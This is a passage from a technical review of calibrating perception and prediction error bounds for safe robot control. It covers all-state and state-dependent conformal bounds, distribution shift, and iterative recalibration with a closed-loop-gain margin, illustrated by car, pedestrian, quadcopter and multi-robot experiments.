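No one can run a network from infinitely many states, so "every state" means a fixed sample. For the box detector, Mei and colleagues used 400 sampled configurations, the same ones the planner builds its routes from. If 400 positions were spread evenly over the room, they would be 0.4 metres apart, and some places would be 0.28 metres from the nearest one. The robot also takes images between sampled states, and the proof doesn't cover those. Strictly, it doesn't cover a planner with different waypoints either.

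A limit on how fast the error changes with position, like the error slope in the gain condition, would close the gap. With a slope of 0.5, another 0.14 metres of enlargement would be enough. But a detector can recognise a chair from one position and miss it 20 centimetres further on, which is too abrupt a change for any moderate slope to cover. Denser sampling is more likely to catch such a jump, and it cannot lower a room's score, since the score is a maximum.

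Moving obstacles are a harder problem because people react to the robot. The environment is therefore no longer drawn before the robot moves, so the argument about good rooms doesn't apply. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that a new robot plan changes how the people around it walk, which invalidates a safety distance calibrated on earlier behaviour. Its method simulates people's response to each plan and recalculates the distance. *CoCoNav* (2026) instead adjusts its bounds during operation, according to how often recent predictions were wrong. This limits the share of failures in the long run, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular encounter will be safe.

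### Bounds that vary with the state

All-state calibration enlarges all of the detector's boxes by the same distance, wherever the robot is. If boxes need to grow by 0.7 metres in one corner of a room but only 0.1 metres elsewhere, and many rooms have such a corner, every box grows by 0.7 metres. State-dependent bounds avoid this unnecessary enlargement by calibrating each region separately.

In the Mountain Car study by Waite and colleagues, a single bound for all positions gave reachable sets up to 0.939 wide, on a track 1.8 long. Dividing the track into seven equal regions reduced this to 0.203, compared with the earlier figure of 0.115 for seven regions chosen by an optimiser. The choice of boundaries matters as much as the number of regions. Five equal regions gave 0.520, worse than the 0.230 from four, presumably because the new boundaries grouped positions where perception was accurate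 with positions where it was not.

The optimiser gives more weight to regions that the car visits often and to errors early in a run, because early errors have longer to build up. Like the error bounds, the region boundaries may therefore suit a different controller badly. Geng and colleagues also let the optimiser divide the allowed failure rate unequally among the regions. This made little difference for Mountain Car, and reduced the total area of the racing car's reachable sets by less than 2% with nine regions.

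The two approaches could be combined. In each calibration room, engineers would record the worst view within each of several groups of states and calibrate each group separately. With five groups and a total failure rate of 15%, each group's bound could fail in 3% of rooms, and 33 rooms would be enough for a finite bound. The bounds would hold for any planner that keeps to the sampled states. Views from good positions would keep their tight boxes, which the merging step could use to trim the loose ones. Selecting the right bound would require the robot's position, but the method already assumes that this is known.

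### Whether a calibration holds in a new environment

All-state calibration protects against a change of planner but not against a change in the distribution of rooms. The hardware tests involved such a change. The calibration used simulated rooms with one to five chairs, while the slow tests used real rooms with four to eight. Mei and colleagues chose depth images because these differ little between simulation and reality, but they have no bound on the difference. The number of chairs could also matter. If every chair carried the same independent risk, a failure rate of 15% with three chairs would become 28% with six. Strictly, the 85% guarantee did not apply to the hardware tests, although the robot did better than 85% in the slow ones.

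Engineers can allow for a limited change by calibrating more strictly. Suppose the probability of any set of rooms differs by at most 5 percentage points between the old and new settings. A bound that holds in 90% of the old rooms then holds in at least 85% of the new ones. This is a simple form of *robust conformal prediction*, but the 5-point limit is hard to justify.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep that number small. They study a vehicle moving among other agents and assume it can observe a quantity, such as traffic density, that explains changes in the agents' behaviour. A generative model, trained on data from different conditions, produces artificial calibration data for the density the vehicle currently observes. Robust conformal prediction then only has to cover the difference between the artificial data and reality. In simulation,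 a planner calibrated on a single fixed data set violated safety more often than one using this method. The same idea could apply to perception errors, with brightness or fog in place of traffic density, but the guarantee would still depend on an assumed bound on the generative model's error.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measure the change instead of assuming a limit on it. They observe that earlier work on perception contracts had not examined what happens when the images come from a different distribution. Their method divides the states into cells and uses recorded runs to calculate a range for the probability of each possible estimate. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of safe operation that these ranges allow. Finally, they use data from the new environment to calculate how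 likely it is that the new probabilities lie inside the old ranges.

For example, the recorded runs might show that the network identifies the correct cell between 90% and 96% of the time. If it is right on 186 of 200 images from the new environment, and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is an 89% chance that the new rate lies in that range. With 170 correct images, the chance falls to about 1%. The result is a nested statement, such as 89% confidence that the system is safe with a probability of at least 95%. A full model has many ranges, which must all contain the new values at once.

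In tests on a simulated route-following task and on Mountain Car, this check reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. However, the model draws new environmental conditions at every time step, whereas glare or fog may last for a whole run. All-state calibration handles lasting conditions better because it counts each room only once. Peper and colleagues also collected their data from runs of one known controller. If the network is less accurate at one edge of a cell, a controller that spends more time near that edge will produce more errors there, and the measured range may no longer contain the true rate, even in the same environment.

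## Recalibrating after each change of controller

Calibration over all states works for any controller, but it makes every controller allow for errors in states it never reaches. Engineers can instead calibrate for one controller and recalibrate whenever it changes. They deploy a controller, measure the perception errors, update the error bound, redesign the controller for the new bound and start again. Each round supplies data from the states the vehicle actually reaches. But every new controller has to run before anyone has measured the perception errors that occur under it.

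An earlier form of this loop comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. A program trained only on the expert's drives makes small mistakes and drifts into situations the expert never encountered, where it has no data. In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger. The program drives, the expert supplies the right command for each state the program reached, and the engineers add these commands to the training data and retrain. DAgger's guarantee covers the best program in the resulting sequence, but not the first drive of each new program, which is what a safety engineer has to worry about.

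### The radius that a controller needs

Let r be the error bound, or *radius*, for which engineers design a controller. Let T(r) be the smallest bound that holds throughout a run on, say, 90% of that controller's runs. If T(r) ≤ r, errors stay within r at least that often. If T(r) = r, then r is a fixed point of T and is no larger than this controller needs.

The simplest way to look for a fixed point is to measure T(r) and use the result as the next radius. This resembles shrinking a set with the operator F, where every intermediate set was valid. But F is monotone and T may not be, because a larger radius can make the errors smaller.

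Suppose a warehouse robot has to pass a stack of pallets that doesn't fit in the camera's picture from close up. A larger radius makes the robot keep further away, where it sees the stack better, so that

T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r

for radii up to 2 metres. The fixed point is 0.8 metres. From a safe start at 2 metres, the naive rule gives

2, 0.2, 1.1, 0.65, 0.875, 0.763, …

A controller designed for an error bound of 2 metres keeps the robot well clear of the pallets, and the engineers measure an error of only 0.2 metres. When they redesign the controller for 0.2 metres, the robot passes close to the pallets and needs a bound of 1.1 metres. Repeating this brings the bound towards 0.8 metres, but every second controller along the way runs with a bound that is too small.

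With a steeper slope, the sequence never settles. For example, if T(r) = 1.6 − r, it alternates between 1.5 and 0.1 metres. If the slope is steeper than −1, the swings grow until the radius reaches a physical limit. The naive rule is safe only when T increases with r, because each radius is then smaller than the last and requires a still smaller bound, apart from sampling error.

### A margin for the next controller

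*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) makes every round safe by adding a margin for the coming change of controller. The paper is about how other people and robots react to a vehicle, not about perception, but the circular dependence has the same form. A car predicts a pedestrian's path, and the error is the distance between the predicted and actual paths. The car plans with a safety radius meant to cover this error. The radius affects the car's plan, the plan affects the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's reaction determines the radius the car needs.

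A plan here is a fixed sequence of commands for the whole run. The planner picks the cheapest one that is safe for every pedestrian path within r metres of the prediction. Each round, or *episode*, has four steps:

1. Run the current plan n times and record the largest error on each run.
2. Take q, a slightly raised 90% level of these errors. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, q is the 939th smallest error instead of the 900th. With fewer than 150 runs, the formula gives no bound at these settings.
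3. Choose a new radius that covers q and any increase in error that the new plan could cause.
4. Compute the plan for that radius and deploy it.

The safety of the first radius has to be assumed. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest making it so large that it holds for any plan the car is allowed to follow. It serves the same purpose as the crude region in contract refinement, and it can be just as pessimistic, as long as the planner can still find a plan.

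The margin in step 3 relies on a number β, which limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the car's commands, if the pedestrian's intentions stay the same. Write π(r) for the plan designed for radius r, and ‖π(r′) − π(r)‖ for the largest difference between two plans in any one command. The next radius r′ is safe if

r′ ≥ q + β‖π(r′) − π(r)‖.

The inequality has r′ on both sides because the margin depends on the new plan, which depends on the radius. Engineers can search for the smallest r′ that satisfies it, but they have to solve the planning problem again for every value they try.

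A formula can replace the search if the plan changes by at most L for each metre of change in the radius. The product κ = βL is the *closed-loop gain*, and the condition becomes

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The smallest solution depends on whether the measured error is above or below the current radius:

- If q ≤ r, the radius shrinks to r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).
- If q > r, the radius expands to r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ).

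The shrinking formula is a weighted average of the measured error and the old radius. With κ = 0 it reduces to the naive rule, and with a large κ the radius hardly changes. The expanding formula gives a radius larger than q, because a larger radius changes the plan, and the changed plan may need a still larger radius. Each added metre can raise the required radius by κ metres, so the radius reaches the required value only if κ is below 1.

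For the robot and the pallets, κ = 0.5 and the first update gives (0.2 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5 = 0.8 metres, which is the fixed point. The formula is exact here because T falls at the maximum rate, κ. When T changes more slowly, the new radius is larger than necessary but still safe.

The theorem guarantees that, with a probability of at least 95% over the recorded runs, the new plan, if the planner finds one, is safe on at least 90% of its own runs. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* uses a similar loop, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that its guarantee holds only after the loop converges, which may never happen. The margin differs from the one that Rahaman and colleagues use against changes in traffic, because they have to assume how large the change is, whereas engineers who redesign a controller can calculate how much its commands will change.

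The 95% guarantee applies to each update separately. Over 19 updates, the permitted failure probabilities add up to 95%, which leaves almost no guarantee that every plan in the series was safe. Dividing a total of 5% among the 19 updates would fix this. With 1,000 runs per episode, that only moves q from the 939th smallest error to the 955th, but with 200 runs per episode it is impossible.

### Two conditions on the closed-loop gain

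The formula needs κ below 1, but the theorem about convergence needs κ below 1/3. It assumes that T changes by at most κ metres per metre of radius and has a fixed point r*. In each episode, the distance from r* is then at most

2κ/(1 − κ)

times the previous distance, plus a term for sampling error. This factor is below one only if κ < 1/3. If sampling shifts each measured q by at most C metres from the true T(r), the radius ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of r*. For κ = 0.3, that is ten times C.

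The factor comes from the expanding formula. With the shrinking formula it is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 whenever κ is. With exact measurements, a loop that starts from a safe radius would use only the shrinking formula. When κ is below 1, the safe radii are exactly those at or above r*, and every update produces a safe radius, so the sequence can't fall below r* and would approach it from above. The stricter condition matters when sampling error leaves the radius below r* and the expanding formula then overshoots.

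### A car and a pedestrian

In the first experiment, a simulated car drives towards a goal while a pedestrian walks at half a metre per second and moves away from the car more strongly as it gets closer. The prediction leaves out this reaction. Each run lasts 5 seconds, divided into 50 steps, and the car must stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per episode and compared their two methods, the implicit search and the formula, with simpler rules.

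With either method, the radius shrank from its maximum and settled near 0.78 metres. The plans improved on the planning objective, and the pedestrian stayed within the radius of the predicted path as often as the 90% target requires. Under the naive rule, this coverage dropped almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only when the radius had stabilised. It dropped because the first plan keeps so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacts, which makes the measured error small. The next plan uses this small error as its radius and passes much closer, so the pedestrian reacts by more than the radius allows for. Two rules that relied on a single calibration used a radius of about 0.54 metres and also had almost no coverage, although their plans did better on the planning objective.

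The pedestrian here leaves the predicted region by stepping away from the car, so leaving the region does not necessarily put a pedestrian in danger. The coverage figures therefore show that the error bound failed, not that the car hit anyone.

The experiment also shows how loose a worst-case margin can be. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for β based on how fast the car and the pedestrian can respond at each step. If they stay at least 0.8 metres apart, β is about 190. This bound allows a change of 1 metre per second in the car's speed to shift the pedestrian by up to 190 metres within 5 seconds, although the pedestrian's top speed is about 1.5 metres per second. To keep κ below 1, the planned speed would have to change by less than about 5 millimetres per second for each metre of radius.

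The paper acknowledges that this β grows exponentially with the number of steps. It suggests estimating β and L instead, by comparing the plans and the resulting paths for a range of radii, though this gives somewhat less confidence. The estimation is best done in a simulator, because it requires running plans designed for small radii before anyone has shown that they are safe. L is also a problem because the proof that plans change gradually requires a convex planning problem, and staying outside a circle around a pedestrian is not convex. A slightly larger radius can move the optimal path from one side of the pedestrian to the other.

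### One quadcopter among five others

In the second experiment, a quadcopter flies to its goal among five others in a simulator. A safety filter adjusts its commands as little as possible to keep it away from their predicted paths. There were 200 runs per episode for calibration, and κ was 0.6. The starting radius was 8 metres and the first measured error 1.31 metres, so the first update gives

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/(1 + 0.6) = 6.11/1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres.

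The naive rule would have set the radius to 1.31 metres immediately. After five updates, the radius fell to about 1.02 metres. Each update averages the old radius and the new measurement, so some later measurements must have been well below 1.31 metres. In this study, a smaller radius went with smaller errors, and the naive rule is also safe in that case.

The convergence theorem does not cover a κ of 0.6, for which its factor would be 3. The shrinking formula has a factor of 0.75, which is consistent with the steady decline.

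No rule led to a collision on any run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other five quadcopters had learned to fly in a group where everyone avoids collisions, so their behaviour changed little when the radius did. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the margin. It does show that caution need not reduce progress much in the end, because the quadcopter's score for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68 under the cautious rule, the highest of any rule. The naive rule ended with a larger radius and a lower score. The larger radius is odd, because both rules should approach the same radius if κ = 0.6 were a true limit on how fast T changes.

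The study's method for covering five neighbours at once also has a gap. It calculates a 90% radius for each neighbour and uses the largest. But each neighbour could exceed its radius on a different tenth of the runs, so all five might stay within bounds on only half of them. Calibrating once, using the largest error over all neighbours on each run, would close the gap. Coverage stayed above 90% anyway, probably because with 200 runs q is the 198th smallest error, which only about 1.5% of new runs should exceed.

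### Errors that depend on the vehicle's own state

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, applies the loop to a learned model of how a system moves. The error is the difference between the modelled and actual rates of motion. This setting is closer to perception than the earlier one because the error depends on the vehicle's own state and commands. The controller is a filter that keeps the system in a safe set or brings it to a target despite errors of up to r.

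The paper gives an example in which a calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. The system's position must never fall below zero, and the model is wrong about which direction a command pushes it. The calibration runs use a constant command that makes the position rise, so they are all safe. With the settings that the paper plots, the errors on these runs give a margin of 1.34. A filter with this margin issues a strong command that pushes the position away from zero in the model but towards zero in reality, and every run drops below zero within 2 seconds. The same filter with no margin would have kept the system safe.

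To size the margin for a change of controller, the paper calculates how far the change can move the system and how much the error can differ there. Let A and B limit how fast the rate of motion changes with the state and with the command, and let K limit how fast the command changes with the state. If two controllers never differ by more than m at the same state, then after H seconds the two versions of the system are at most

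m (B/Λ)(e^{ΛH} − 1), with Λ = A + BK,

apart. The error changes by at most a fixed multiple of this distance, plus a term for the direct effect of the changed command.

In one test, a simulated vehicle crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles, with κ = 0.3 and 200 calibration runs in each of 20 episodes. The margin fell from about 2.75 to 2.38 within two episodes. The error stayed within the margin on 99.8% of runs with the robust update, 87.2% with the naive one and 66.8% with a single calibration, against a target of 90%. Here too, the vehicle avoided the obstacles on every run in all three cases, even when the error exceeded the margin. In another test, balancing a pendulum, a single calibration worked well.

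### What perception would require

The same calculation carries over to a perception module without memory. Its error doesn't depend directly on the command, so the extra term disappears. The multiple is the error slope S from the gain condition, provided that S limits the change in error between any two nearby states in the same environment. The controller now acts on the estimate, which can change by up to 1 + S metres when the state changes by 1 metre, so K becomes K(1 + S). The perception error on a run then changes by at most

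m S (B/Λ)(e^{ΛH} − 1), with Λ = A + BK(1 + S).

This bound grows exponentially with the length of the run because it ignores the fact that a good controller pulls the vehicle back. A calculation for a particular loop can do much better. Suppose the lane-keeping car has to pass a row of parked cars on its right, and the engineers move its target line to the left by the error bound r. The car removes half of its estimated distance from that line:

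next x = x − 0.5(x + e − r) + w.

Now compare two drives with different radii but the same start, light and wind. Let D be the distance between the two cars at one step, and let the errors differ by at most 0.4D. At the next step the distance is at most

0.5D + 0.5 × 0.4D + 0.5|r′ − r| = 0.7D + 0.5|r′ − r|.

The distance is therefore at most 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 times the change in radius, and the errors differ by at most 0.4 × 1.67 = 0.67 times that change. So κ is 2/3 for this car, however long the drive. In general, κ is S/(1 − S), which is below 1 if S is below 1/2, and below 1/3 if S is below 1/4. If the engineers start with a radius of 1 metre and measure an error of 0.5 metres, the next radius is (0.5 + 0.67)/1.67 = 0.7 metres, rather than the 0.5 metres the naive rule would have used.

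The slope has to be valid wherever any candidate controller might take the car. The 2026 paper correspondingly assumes that one bounded region contains every run for every radius under consideration. Engineers would therefore still need a crude region, but they would use it for the slope of the error instead of its size.

Sudden changes of route are a more serious obstacle. The robot in the example with two chairs has 15 centimetres to spare in the gap, so it drives through as long as the radius is at most 7.5 centimetres. With any larger radius, it goes round the back, where its errors can be five times as large. No finite κ can bound that change. Engineers could forbid the planner to switch routes between episodes, or treat a new route as a new system with its own safe starting radius. A slope over positions also doesn't account for perception modules with memory.

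*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies the loop to errors in sensor-based estimates. In its simulation, five ground robots with LiDAR and five drones with cameras track a moving target. The cameras measure only the target's direction. Each robot reports an ellipse meant to contain the target, and on at least 90% of missions, the ellipses from four of the five robots of each kind must contain it throughout. The margin enlarges the ellipses, but it also reduces the weight of the measurements in the robots' joint estimate, so changing the margin changes the errors.

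Over ten updates with 300 missions each, the method kept coverage above 90% while the ellipses shrank. Without the allowance for the changed margin, coverage did not consistently stay on target. But the robots follow fixed routes, so the margin never changes what their sensors measure, and the study covers circular dependence only inside the estimator, not through their motion.

The sensitivities, which play the role of κ, are 1.6 for the ground robots and 11.6 for the drones. Cherenson and Panagou state these values without deriving them. They do derive the values for a different task, in which drones share the weight of a load and every part of the loop is a known formula, and get 0.106 for light drones and 0.324 for heavy ones. With a sensitivity of 11.6, a margin taken on its own can close only about 8% of the gap to the measured error in each update. It can't expand, so if the errors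 rise above the margin, the method returns to its safe starting value.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also starts from a safe controller, but it reweights the old data instead of adding a worst-case margin. If the new controller takes a certain route twice as often as the old one, runs along that route count twice. This can be much less pessimistic, because it uses what the engineers know about the direction of the change as well as its size. The weights are hard to calculate when the data have many dimensions, as camera images do. Reweighting also can't make up for missing runs, for example if the old controller never drove behind the chairs.
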